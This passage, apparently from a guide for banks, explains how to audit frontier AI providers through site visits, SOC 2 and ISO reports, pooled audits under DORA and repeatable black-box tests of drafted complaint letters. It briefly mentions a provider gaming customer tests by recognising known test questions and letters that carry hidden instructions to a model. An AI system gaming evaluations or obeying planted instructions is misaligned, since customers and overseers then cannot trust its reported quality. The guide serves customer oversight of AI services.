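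The complaint that a physical visit shows very little is largely correct. Respondents told the EBA that walking through a data centre allows only the most basic checks of physical security, because customers' data is scattered in pieces over many sites. This is a reason to let auditors look at systems and records, which the EBA said its right of access already included, rather than a reason for customers to settle for a certificate.

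### What auditors could see at a frontier model provider

Suppose the bank's provider agrees to a visit. Two auditors spend ten days each preparing and writing up, and three days each on site. At €1,500 a day that costs the bank €39,000, and the provider's five staff days bring the total to €46,500, a little over 2% of the annual contract. (All these figures are again illustrative, and specialists who know AI systems may charge far more.)

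The auditors would probably learn most by checking who has access to customer data. They could ask for a list of every account that can open prompts and compare it with the current staff list to find people who have left or changed jobs. They could then pick from the logs some occasions when an employee opened a customer's prompt, and ask to see who approved each one and why. Interviews with engineers might also reveal something that no document would show, such as engineers approving their own requests on busy nights even though the provider's written rule requires a colleague's approval.

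The auditors could also check deletion by sampling. Suppose they pick 60 complaint letters at random, all past their deletion date, and search for them on the provider's systems. If 5% of the bank's letters had survived, the sample would catch at least one about 95% of the time. If 1% had survived, the chance would fall to about 45%. A bank that sends 40,000 letters a year could therefore have 400 of them left on the provider's systems and still be more likely than not to get a clean result. The auditors can also only search where the provider shows them. If an engineer had copied some prompts into a folder to investigate a fault and forgotten about it, the search would probably miss them.

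Auditors should ask for records that cover the whole year, because the provider will know they are coming. Staff can tidy up current settings in the weeks before a visit, but altering a year of logs without leaving gaps is much harder and would be fraud.

Change records could help explain why the drafts became shorter and more apologetic in October. If the provider lets the auditors see them, they can list what changed that month in the router, the filters and the sampling settings. They could also check whether the weights changed. An engineer can compute a hash of the weights file, a short string of characters that in practice changes if anything in the file does, and the auditors can compare it with the one on record from March without copying or opening the file. If the two match, the cause lies elsewhere. The provider may keep differently formatted versions for different kinds of chip,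 so the auditors would need a hash for each, and they would still have to confirm that those files were used to answer the bank's requests.

This is about as much as they could learn from the weights. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside a model, but nobody can tell from the weights what it will write to a particular customer, so the bank still needs to test the drafts itself.

Auditors might do slightly better with the provider's own tests. If the provider has published a score for honesty, the auditors could ask for the records of that test and check which version of the model was tested, when, and whether staff left out any bad runs. The bank could then judge whether the provider had reported its results fairly, but not whether the test predicts how the model handles complaint letters. The bank may also have no contractual right to the records.

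Frontier model providers run much of their service on hardware that belongs to cloud companies, so customers who visit a provider's offices may not see any of the computers that process the bank's letters. The provider can't let them into another company's data centre. In 2017 NVB saw the same difficulty with smaller software companies that ran on large clouds. It said these companies might grant an audit right, but the right would have to stop at the software company because the cloud company behind it wouldn't agree. The bank may have its own contract with the same cloud company, but the audit rights in it would cover the bank's use of the cloud, not the AI provider's.

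Outsiders can't easily tell whether a customer has ever carried out an on-site audit of OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies' addenda restrict what customers may do with audit findings, so a bank could audit either one without the public hearing about it. If either company allowed on-site audits to win banks' critical work, it would have a commercial reason to announce it, as Microsoft did in the Netherlands.

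## Reading certificates and audit reports

A provider that doesn't let the bank's auditors in will usually still send the bank documents from auditors it has hired itself. The most detailed of these is the SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the provider's controls.

### How a SOC 2 report comes about

The provider chooses which products the report will cover and pays an accounting firm to produce it, because only certified public accountants may issue one. The provider also chooses which of the five categories in the AICPA's criteria to include. Security is required, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. OpenAI lists every category except processing integrity for its latest report. Processing integrity concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately.

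The provider describes its system and controls in writing, and its management signs a statement that the controls worked. The accountant tests that statement by questioning staff, inspecting records and repeating some of the checks.

In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls are well designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Google Cloud's *SOC 2* explains the difference and states that Google issues only Type 2 reports. A provider could get a clean Type 1 report for rules it wrote last week, so the bank should treat a Type 1 report as a stopgap.

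A SOC 2 examination has no pass or fail result. The *Journal of Accountancy* article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* notes that accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations. Accountants write these reports for a restricted readership that understands the service, and providers enforce the restriction. For example, Salesforce shares OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report* under terms that let only employees of the reader's company and its affiliates see it, and only to evaluate OpenAI's services. A bank would need OpenAI's written consent to show that copy to an outside consultant.

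### The bank reads its provider's report

Suppose in November 2026 the bank downloads its provider's Type 2 report. Both the provider and the report are fictional. The report covers the year to 30 June 2026 and the same four categories as OpenAI's.

The bank first reads the accountant's opinion on its provider. The opinion is unqualified, which means that the controls were suitable and worked in all important respects. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a named problem, and an adverse opinion means that the problems were too serious for an exception. An accountant who could not gather enough evidence gives no opinion, and AICPA's *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report for a Type 2 Examination* provides model text for that case.

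Even an unqualified opinion has conditions. The British cloud company ANS put its own SOC 2 report online, and in it asserts that its controls gave reasonable assurance if certain controls at its suppliers and customers also worked (ANS, 2025). The bank therefore has to find two more lists, one of the controls expected of suppliers and one of those expected of customers.

The first concerns suppliers. A provider may have the accountant examine an important supplier's controls or leave them out, which accountants call carving out. According to *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, a guide by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, a provider that carves out a supplier must still describe what the supplier does, the kinds of controls it expects the supplier to have and how it monitors them. The bank's provider has carved out the cloud company whose machines run the model,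 so the accountant never checked who can enter the building where those machines process complaint letters. The bank needs the cloud company's own SOC 2 report for that, and may already have it from another contract.

The second list sets out what the bank must do itself, such as keeping its API keys secret and removing access when employees leave. The provider's clean audit opinion does not protect the bank if someone there has pasted a key into a shared spreadsheet.

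The next section, which takes up most of the pages, covers the tests and their results. The accountant picked 25 of the 310 occasions on which the provider's staff opened customer prompts, and found that 2 lacked a colleague's approval. This is an exception, meaning a case in which a control did not work as described. The rate in the sample is 8%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 26%, or from 3 to about 80 of the 310 occasions. The provider's management says in a printed reply that the engineers had approval by phone and that it has since changed the software, but the accountant didn't test that reply. The bank should ask whether any of the 310 occasions involved its own letters.

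The deletion program has no exceptions, but here the accountant only inspected its settings and confirmed that the period was 30 days. Auditors on a visit could search for old letters, which would give stronger evidence.

Finally, the report covers a period that ended on 30 June, and the bank's drafts became shorter and more apologetic in October, so nothing in the report can explain the change. The provider may offer a bridge letter in which management describes any important changes since the period ended, but no accountant vouches for it.

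This gap varies a lot between providers. Google publishes its main SOC 2 report four times a year, roughly two months after each period ends, so the newest is never more than about five months out of date. OpenAI published a report on the first half of 2025, then one on the twelve months to June 2026. Together they cover every month, but a customer who looked in late June 2026 would have found tests that ended almost a year earlier.

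### How far the report answers the five questions

The report is most useful for the bank's question about security. It contains an outsider's evidence on passwords, access, monitoring and incident response over a full year, in more detail than the bank could collect in a three-day visit.

The audit report is nearly as good on data handling, but the accountant tests controls against the commitments that the provider has chosen to list. If the promise not to train on customers' data isn't among them, the accountant may not have checked it. The bank should search the system description for that promise and ask about it if it is missing.

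The bank learns little about which model is answering. The accountant probably checked that a sample of software changes had been tested and approved, but not which weights answered the bank's requests in March. The accountant did not examine processing integrity either, and doing so would have tested the provider's systems, not the quality of the letters.

The report does not cover the model's behaviour. A provider could have excellent controls around a model that invents overdraft rules, and only evaluations of the model would show the problem.

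Audit reports give only partial evidence of whether the service will last. The availability tests cover matters such as backups and recovery from an outage, but not the provider's finances or its plans to retire the model.

### ISO certificates

Providers also advertise certificates under international standards. ISO/IEC 27001 is the standard for information security management systems, the routines an organisation uses to find its security risks, assign responsibility for them and check its own work. The provider sets the scope and lists which of the standard's controls it uses. It then pays a certification firm to audit the system, with shorter visits in later years and a full renewal every three years. Customers usually get a certificate of a few pages with no test results, so they can't see what the auditors sampled or which smaller faults they found.

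EY CertifyPoint (2024) warns on Google's ISO 27001 certificate that the assessment relied on samples, so customers should not treat the certificate as a guarantee of how well Google performs. EY CertifyPoint (2026) gives the same warning on a certificate for Google's quality management.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. A certificate shows that a company has a system for managing the risks of the AI it develops or uses, but it does not certify a model. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". For the bank, the certificate is modest evidence that someone at the provider is responsible for assessing problems such as invented answers, though the model may still produce them.

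The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a public register called STAR. At Level 1 the provider assesses itself, and Level 2 involves an outside auditor. The alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) puts Anthropic at Level 2 on the basis of its ISO 42001 certificate, so the listing adds no separate evidence. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes the company's business products as evaluated by the register, but the badge on the same page reads "Level One Self-Assessment". Neither company lists AIUC-1, a newer certification scheme for AI agents, among its credentials there or on its help pages.

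### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Type 2, year to 30 June 2026 | Type 1 and Type 2 | Type 2, four times a year |
| ISO/IEC 27001 (security) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Related ISO standards | 27017 (cloud security), 27018 (personal data in the cloud), 27701 (privacy) | None listed | 27017 and 27018 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

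A certificate is useful to the bank only if it covers the product the bank uses. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the API as in scope for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a service for voice and chat agents, are each in scope for only two of the three.

Anthropic's list covers its commercial products, including the API, and another page covers its consumer products. *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), from the Texas Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, also places Claude for Enterprise and the API in the environment that an accountant assessed for Anthropic's Type 2 report.

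Google Cloud's July 2026 table (Google Cloud, 2026) lists generative AI on Vertex AI, Google's platform for business customers, as in scope for the SOC reports and ISO 27001. The penetration testing column is blank for that service but ticked for most others, and a bank that uses Gemini through Vertex AI should ask Google why.

Customers' rights to see the reports also differ. Anthropic sends customers its reports on request and commits in its data processing addendum to an outside audit every year. OpenAI (2024) promised yearly SOC 2 Type 2 audits in its contractual security terms, but promised customers only "summary details" of them. In practice, it gives customers the full report through its trust portal.

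### The Delve allegations

For all these documents, the provider chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year, while the customers who rely on the result have no say. This is a weakness because an auditor who reports many exceptions may lose the client.

The allegations against Delve, if true, show how badly this can go wrong. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and similar examinations. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of drafting the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence. DeepDelver, who worked for one of Delve's clients, also alleged that customers could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, and that two audit firms had handled over 99% of recent clients. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's employer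 $15,000 for SOC 2, but the final price was $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included.

DeepDelver's evidence included a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' draft reports. *The Delve Scandal*, by Captain Compliance, which sells compliance services itself, gives a total of 494 SOC 2 reports. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* says 493 were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. Both accounts are second-hand.

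Delve denied the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", Infinity Compliance reported. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. That explanation is partly plausible, because SOC 2 reports do share a lot of standard wording. But a template would not explain finished conclusions in reports that no auditor had yet worked on, if that is what the drafts were.

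Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and a class action followed. Several clients announced that they were moving to competitors. These events don't prove the allegations, but the damage reached companies that had only accepted a report. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on companies that relied on flawed certifications. An EU bank would have little ground to object, because DORA holds it responsible for its own compliance regardless of what its suppliers send it.

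A frontier developer is unlikely to buy a $6,000 report, and Google names Ernst & Young and Coalfire as its auditors. The bank should still check who signed its provider's report.

### How the accounting profession polices itself

Accountants who issue SOC 2 reports must be independent of the company they examine, so they can't run its controls and then judge them. State boards license them and can act on complaints. The AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) explains that firms enrolled in the AICPA's programme must also have another accountant review their work every three years.

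The AICPA tightened these peer reviews after becoming concerned about firms that produce SOC 2 reports in large numbers. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert warning that looking at one SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. Reviewers who see signs of trouble may now compare about five engagements from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, they will probably conclude that the work broke professional standards, and the firm may have to submit finished engagements to an outside check. Experts also recheck some of the reviewers' conclusions.

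This would be a good way to catch the kind of copying alleged at Delve. It is less likely to catch an accountant who does real work for a large provider but gives it the benefit of the doubt. The safeguards also don't change the payment arrangement, and accounting firms usually choose and pay their peer reviewers too.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for the audited

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when that arrangement changes. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper, requiring auditors to be recertified every two years and limiting them to three years with the same plant. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors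 were apparently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years and randomly placed about half of them under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the repeat readings more closely.

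Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the independent engineers found that 59% did. Across all the pollutants measured, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, and the new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. The plants under the new rules then reduced their pollution, mainly the dirtiest ones. In 2015, the regulator began requiring random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

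Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus itself mattered. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

For a bank reading a SOC 2 report, the most useful finding is probably that the same audit firms behaved differently depending on who assigned and paid them. A respected auditor's name on the report is therefore some comfort, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A low price is a warning sign in both settings, since an audit priced below the cost of the required work probably left some of it out.

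Other parts of the experiment don't transfer easily. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant, whereas a SOC 2 accountant makes many judgements about a year that has already passed. A large accounting firm also has far more to lose from a scandal than a small pollution auditor in Gujarat did. The experiment also depended on a regulator that could impose the new rules and punished polluters, even having their electricity cut off. No such body assigns auditors to frontier AI companies, and so few people are qualified to audit them that a randomly chosen auditor might not understand the systems.

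The repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy. On a video call, the bank could choose from the log ten occasions since 30 June when staff opened customer prompts, and ask its provider to show the approval for each. The provider could hide the customers' names. The check would take perhaps an hour and would cover some of the months since the accountant stopped testing. The bank could ask for the accounting firm's latest peer review on the same call.

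## Sharing an audit with other customers

The provider chooses and pays the auditor behind a SOC 2 report. A bank that sends its own auditors avoids that conflict of interest, but it pays for everything itself, and two people can check only a limited amount in three days. In a pooled audit, many customers audit one provider together and share the cost and the findings. European financial firms have audited Amazon, Microsoft and Google this way since 2017, mostly through an association called the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group.

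### Who can join the group

Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, started the group in June 2017. It wanted to move regulated work to American cloud companies, and its supervisors insisted that it have an unrestricted right to audit them and actually use that right. In *Agile with compliance*, a talk about the move, Tuffers described a full audit as "not compatible with their culture", referring to the first American cloud company Deutsche Börse asked. Deutsche Börse was also too small to audit Amazon or Microsoft alone.

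*Collaborative Cloud Audit Group* (Girg and Bahnemann, 2018), a set of slides by two Deutsche Börse managers, lists the group's rules as of April 2018. Any regulated financial firm could join an audit if it was already a customer of the provider, had unrestricted audit rights in its contract, and supplied at least one auditor and one legal contact. In the 2017 pilot on Amazon, some firms had been "passengers" that helped with planning but did no fieldwork. The group ended that arrangement for later audits.

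Members chose which provider to audit based on demand, how many auditors they could spare, and whether the provider was ready. Being ready included having granted the audit rights. They picked Microsoft's Azure cloud first, with Office 365 to follow.

Three sets of documents allowed members to share information lawfully. All members signed a general collaboration agreement, and those taking part in a particular audit signed a second one for that project. The provider then released each participant from its confidentiality terms so that they could show each other evidence. A member that did not take part in an audit could discuss methods with the participants but could not see their findings.

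The invented bank might be unable to join a similar group for its model provider because of the requirement for unrestricted audit rights. If the bank classifies complaint letters as a non-critical function, it will probably sign a contract without those rights.

### From a list of controls to a report

The group bases its audits on the Cloud Controls Matrix, a list of security controls from the Cloud Security Alliance. According to Putters, Bani Hashemi and Yavuz (2023), in *Demystifying Public Cloud Auditing for IT Auditors*, the matrix has 197 control objectives in 17 domains, such as encryption and access management, and maps each objective to its equivalents in other standards, including ISO 27001. The three work at ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank that joined the group's audits at the end of 2017. They warn that lists like this don't show which controls matter most, and are too general for an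 experienced auditor who wants to examine something in depth.

Members therefore have to turn the matrix into a plan. They first agree on the most serious risks and choose the domains that address them. AWS reported that the domains for the 2023 audit of Amazon included access management, change control, logging and encryption. Members also choose particular services and locations, which in that audit included Amazon's rented virtual computers and its Frankfurt data centre region. Then they write the tests. The Cloud Security Alliance has published guidelines for testing each domain, according to an announcement carried by Business Wire. To test a control on access rights, an auditor might ask for a list of everyone who can administer the service and check a sample against approval records.

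The provider receives a formal letter with the scope, the dates, the names of the participants and a first request for documents. Members divide the control domains among themselves, so a small firm may have to audit only one or two. They read documents, inspect samples, interview engineers and visit data centres or operations centres.

In the 2018 procedure, the group's own auditors wrote the report, rather than a hired audit firm. Members could bring in outside auditors, but only under the members' direction. The report contained factual observations, which the provider could check for errors before the group finished it. Each participant received the full plans, evidence and report, and then decided alone how serious each observation was for its own business.

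Members could follow up on the findings separately or together. Tuffers, whose team at Deutsche Börse takes over the findings, has to "chase the cloud service providers" to get the problems fixed. This is one of the few public signs that these audits find faults.

### The audits so far

Deutsche Börse Group finished its first Azure audit in 2018 and planned to repeat it every year, according to *Deutsche Börse and Microsoft reach a significant milestone for cloud adoption* (2019). Google described the shared audit it went through in 2020 in *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021), and Amazon has published posts about several of its own.

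| Year | Provider | Size of the whole group | Duration | Where auditors worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Microsoft | Not given | Planned for February to July | Not given |
| 2020 | Google | 39 | About six months | Remotely |
| 2022 | Amazon | Over 50 | February to December | Remotely and in Seattle, Dublin and Frankfurt |
| 2023 | Amazon | Over 50 | Not given | Remotely and in Arlington, Virginia |
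| 2024 | Amazon | "A growing number" | February to December | On site at two locations, in Europe and North America |

The membership figures are for the whole association, but only some members take part in each audit. These accounts don't include the number of participants, how many controls the auditors tested, how many days they worked or what the audit cost.

Amazon also makes the findings available only to the participants and their regulators. Its post on the 2023 round quotes what it calls "positive feedback" from the report but doesn't disclose any criticism. After the 2022 round, AWS quoted the group praising Amazon's security assurance team for "exercising constant pressure for the timely delivery of information", which suggests that other parts of Amazon were slow to answer.

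Members' own accounts are rarer. Christina Hepp, who headed IT audit at Commerzbank, a German bank, said in Google's post that auditors had seen live systems as well as documents, samples and staff. She judged the result enough to "reasonably satisfy" the members' individual risk assessments. Her endorsement is measured, but Google published it. Tuffers is a more independent source, though Deutsche Börse started the group and has reasons to speak well of it.

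The public record also lags behind the audits. In July 2025, seven months after the work ended, AWS announced that the 2024 round was complete and that the 2025 round had begun. At the end of July 2026, the 2024 round was still the newest on AWS's list of posts about the group.

### Audits by an outside firm

In the second audit of Amazon organised with GDV, the German insurers' trade association, 36 insurers hired one firm, DCSO, to do the work for all of them. According to AWS, these insurers account for over 63% of the German market by premiums. The auditors worked remotely and used C5, a German government list of cloud security criteria, instead of the Cloud Controls Matrix.

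The insurers found the audit efficient but said that planning and coordinating it took substantial effort. Two of their representatives sat in on the interviews for the first time, to get a better impression of the audit's quality. So in the first audit, the insurers had apparently relied on the outside firm's account of what Amazon's staff told it.

A London scheme also uses an outside firm, the accountants Grant Thornton. In January 2025, Grant Thornton and the Worshipful Company of Information Technologists, a City of London livery company (a modern descendant of the medieval guilds), announced that they had completed a pooled audit of a major cloud provider for British and global banks. The announcement, WCIT (2025), names neither the provider nor the banks, and gives no findings, costs or dates of fieldwork. The provider may have been Google, because Grant Thornton had already run a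 pilot with it. Grant Thornton told British heads of internal audit about the pilot in April 2024, according to IIA's *Heads of Internal Audit Virtual Forum* (2024). It reported significant savings over separate audits, but it sells the service and gave no figures at the forum.

The organisers developed the scheme in 2019, so the first completed audit came about five years later. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group ran its pilot within six months of starting. Its members had their own auditors and an urgent reason to use them, which may explain some of the difference.

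For a mid-sized bank, hiring a firm jointly with other customers is probably more practical, because the bank can't easily spare an auditor for most of a year. The customers still choose the auditor, which removes the main weakness of a SOC 2 report. But the bank depends on the firm's judgement about what to ask, unless its own staff attend some of the interviews.

### What DORA requires of a pooled audit

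A 2024 European Commission regulation supplements DORA with technical standards on contracts for services that support critical or important functions. It lets financial firms exercise their audit rights through pooled audits, which they may carry out themselves or appoint someone to do. As in the EBA's 2019 guidelines, firms can't rely on certificates and the provider's own reports alone over time. That restriction doesn't apply to pooled audits, so they are probably the cheapest way for a small bank to meet the rule.

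Because the bank remains responsible, it has to judge whether the group's audit covered the services, locations and controls it depends on, and arrange other checks to cover any gaps. DORA's rule on checking auditors' skills also applies to pooled audits. A bank that relies on certificates between pooled audits must keep its contractual right to audit individually.

The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group's procedure fits these conditions well because each member sees the evidence and reaches its own conclusion. A bank that received only a summary would find it much harder to show its supervisor that it had reached its own conclusion.

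The audit also doesn't cover the customer's own responsibilities. After the 2022 round, Amazon reminded customers that their auditors still had to examine what the customers had built on its services. The invented bank's auditors, for example, would have to check whether its employees read each draft before sending it.

### What the bank would pay and give up

Suppose the example bank and 39 others hire a firm to audit their provider for €400,000. Each bank pays €10,000, while the example bank would have paid €39,000 for its own two-auditor visit. At €1,500 a day, the shared fee covers about 267 days of auditing instead of 26.

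The bank also has to negotiate the agreements, attend planning meetings and study the report. If that takes ten days of staff time at the same rate, its total rises to €25,000. With only 16 banks in the group, its total would be €40,000, slightly more than for a visit of its own, but for a far more thorough audit. Groups can also divide the effort differently. *Pooled audits*, a webcast by DiMaria, Bako and Pfeiffer with members from Commerzbank, mentions a compensation structure that reflects the collective work, whereas in 2018 each firm had covered its own costs.

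Girg and Bahnemann use an example to show how sharing an audit reduces the provider's work. Two customers each want an audit that takes 100 units of the provider's effort, and 80 of those units would be the same for both. Separate audits would take 200 units in total, while a shared audit would take 120. The shared audit needs 80 units for the common part and 20 for each customer's remaining questions.

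Under the same assumptions, with 40 customers, the provider's effort falls from 4,000 units to 880. Individual questions take up 800 of those 880 units, so the provider has a strong incentive to limit these questions, and the bank would lose most from that limit.

For example, the bank wants to know why its drafts became shorter and more apologetic in October. The other 39 banks may have no interest in the answer because they use a different model version or use the model for something else. The group might well examine change control in general without looking at the change that affected the bank.

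A pooled audit could also check fewer of the bank's documents. On its own visit, the bank could search for 60 of its complaint letters. If the pooled auditors search for 60 documents spread evenly across 40 banks, only one or two will be the bank's. That is fine if the deletion program works the same way for everybody. But if it fails only for customers with an unusual retention setting, and the bank is one of them, the auditors will probably miss the fault.

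The group also sets the timetable. If audits ran from February to December, as Amazon's did in 2022 and 2024, a bank that noticed a change in October would have to wait 14 months for the next audit to end. It also couldn't call the group together after a data leak. So the bank should ask for an individual right to audit after an incident, even if it expects to use the pooled audit for everything else.

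### A pooled audit of a frontier model provider

The published accounts of these groups mention no audit of OpenAI's or Anthropic's own systems, and no plan for one. Google is both a cloud company and a frontier developer, but the 2020 audit of Google covered its cloud platform. The closest a bank can get is to join a cloud audit and ask for it to include the platform's AI service. That would cover how Amazon runs Bedrock, for example, but not how Anthropic built or tested its models.

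A group of customers auditing a developer could reuse much of the work done for cloud audits, because cloud providers and AI developers have similar controls on staff access, encryption and deletion. The Cloud Security Alliance has published an AI Controls Matrix, which adds a domain on the security of models. The group would still have to agree on tests for the questions that concern customers most, such as whether the pinned model identifier always led to the same weights, who approved each change to the router and filters, and whether the developer's published test results left out any bad runs. The auditors could check how the developer tested the model's behaviour, but each customer would have to do its own testing because each uses the model differently.

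Finding the auditors would be harder. When ABN AMRO began experimenting with cloud services, it assigned the subject full time to one IT auditor, who trained first and later shared the knowledge with colleagues. Before the 2023 audit, Amazon briefed the group's auditors in Paris, Barcelona and London. Some briefing by the provider is unavoidable, but auditors who learn how a system works mainly from its owner may not know what to ask. A pool could afford to hire one or two outside machine learning engineers, which a mid-sized bank probably couldn't do alone.

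The provider would have to lift its confidentiality terms for every participant. The standard addenda limit what customers may do with audit findings, so the hypothetical bank would need the term on its wish list that allows sharing them with other customers. The provider could reasonably restrict some details, such as how its safety filters work, to a reading room, since a leak would help people get around them.

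The members are rivals, and EU competition law prohibits competitors from coordinating their commercial behaviour. Comparing evidence about access logs is unlikely to cause a problem, but comparing the prices they pay the provider or agreeing to leave it together might. Members could have a lawyer at their meetings, keep prices, volumes and product plans off the agenda, and let each firm decide alone whether to stay with the provider. The cloud group's rule that each member evaluates the findings itself also helps.

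Finally, the provider has to agree. A pooled audit would save it a good deal of work, and the few engineers who understand the deletion program could explain it once instead of 40 times. A developer that wants to do critical work for banks will have to grant each bank an unrestricted audit right anyway, so a pooled audit may be the least disruptive way to honour those rights.

Customers outside finance could take part as well. Chambers reports in *Independent audit confirms Azure ready for regulated life sciences workloads* that drug companies, which have to meet their own industry's rules on quality, safety and data integrity, have audited Azure together through a Joint Audit Group run by an association called Ingelheimer Kreis. A mid-sized bank can't organise such a group alone, but it could ask its banking association how many other members use the same provider. On the invented figures,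 17 other members would be enough to make a pooled audit cheaper than a visit of its own.

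## Testing the service from the customer's side

A pooled audit takes most of a year, and the other members may not care why one bank's letters changed in October. The bank can investigate that itself with black-box access, which means sending prompts and studying the replies. It needs no special permission for ordinary tests, since terms like Anthropic's leave the customer to evaluate the outputs.

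### Setting up a repeatable test

The bank starts by drawing complaints at random from the past year, so that the mix of fees, fraud and bereavement matches what employees see, and replaces the names and account numbers with invented ones. Experienced staff then write down what an acceptable reply to each complaint must contain, such as the right rule on overdraft charges. The bank keeps the test set private because, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out, a dishonest provider could spot well-known test questions and send only those to its better model.

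In March, before it approves the model, the bank runs the whole set of fixed complaints. It saves the replies with the full model identifier, its own instructions to the model, the settings, and the date and time. Then it repeats the run on a schedule, changing nothing on its own side of the test. If the bank's everyday letters have changed by October but the fixed complaints still produce letters like those from March, the cause is probably at the bank. Someone may have edited the everyday instructions, or a new kind of complaint may have started coming in.

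Comparing the letters word for word would not work, because these models rarely give the same answer twice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different replies, even though the model was set to pick the most likely word every time. The bank therefore has to compare scores across many letters. It should remove the dates and shuffle old and new letters together before grading, because people grade more harshly in some months than in others.

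If the scores differ, the bank repeats the run. If the difference persists, it sends the provider the model identifier, the times, the prompts and both sets of replies.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose that 92% of the drafts were acceptable in March and the bank wants to notice a fall to 88%. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall (80% power). The number of prompts in each run is then:

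(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ (0.92 − 0.88)² ≈ 880

The first bracket holds the standard statistical values for 5% significance and 80% power. The second measures how much the two scores vary by chance. The last is the square of the fall, so detecting a small fall takes a very large sample.

| Fall in acceptable drafts | Prompts per run |
|---|---|
| 92% to 82% | about 170 |
| 92% to 86% | about 420 |
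| 92% to 88% | about 880 |
| 92% to 90% | about 3,200 |

With its 500 old complaints, the bank would catch the fall to 88% only about 56% of the time. It could catch the fall more often by sending the same complaints in every run and counting the verdicts that change. If 6% of the drafts went from acceptable to unacceptable and 2% went the other way, the fall would still be four points, but about 390 complaints would be enough.

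Most of the cost is staff time. At five minutes a draft, 880 drafts take one person about 73 hours. But a computer can measure some things for almost nothing, including length and apologies, the two that the bank noticed in October. If the drafts average 180 words with a standard deviation of 50, fewer than 200 drafts per run would be enough to detect a 15-word drop in average length.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A bank that tests every week at 5% significance should expect two or three a year even if the service never changes, so it repeats a run before it complains.

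Serious failures need a different calculation. Suppose the bank checks 3,000 drafts and none of them wrongly denies a valid claim. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean drafts would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, 40,000 letters a year could still include about 40 wrong denials. The limit applies only to complaints like those in the test, so it doesn't cover letters in a language the bank left out or letters containing hidden instructions to the model.

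### When Claude's answers got worse

In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Anthropic's models. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. Later that month, a misconfiguration corrupted some replies, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The routing fault was worst on 31 August, when it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

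Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults at first. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company found the causes only after numerous complaints from users. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it "identify and isolate these bugs". The company opened the incident in early September, about four weeks after the routing fault began, and listed the API among the affected services. Some users had suspected Anthropic of weakening the models to save money, which it denied. Outsiders could not have told a bug from deliberate weakening by reading the replies.

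The bank's own test might have caught the routing fault near its peak. If the fault hit 16% of the bank's requests and cut the share of acceptable drafts among them from 92% to 67%, the overall score would fall to 88%. A run of 880 prompts would detect that drop four times in five. If the fault hit only 1% of requests, the score would fall by a quarter of a point, and the bank would need about 190,000 prompts per run to detect it as reliably. The bank should also spread its prompts over many hours and days, since a run on a quiet morning could miss a fault that peaked that evening.

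Some symptoms are much easier to find. Karvonen and colleagues report that one of the faults put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A customer could check every draft for those characters with a few lines of code.

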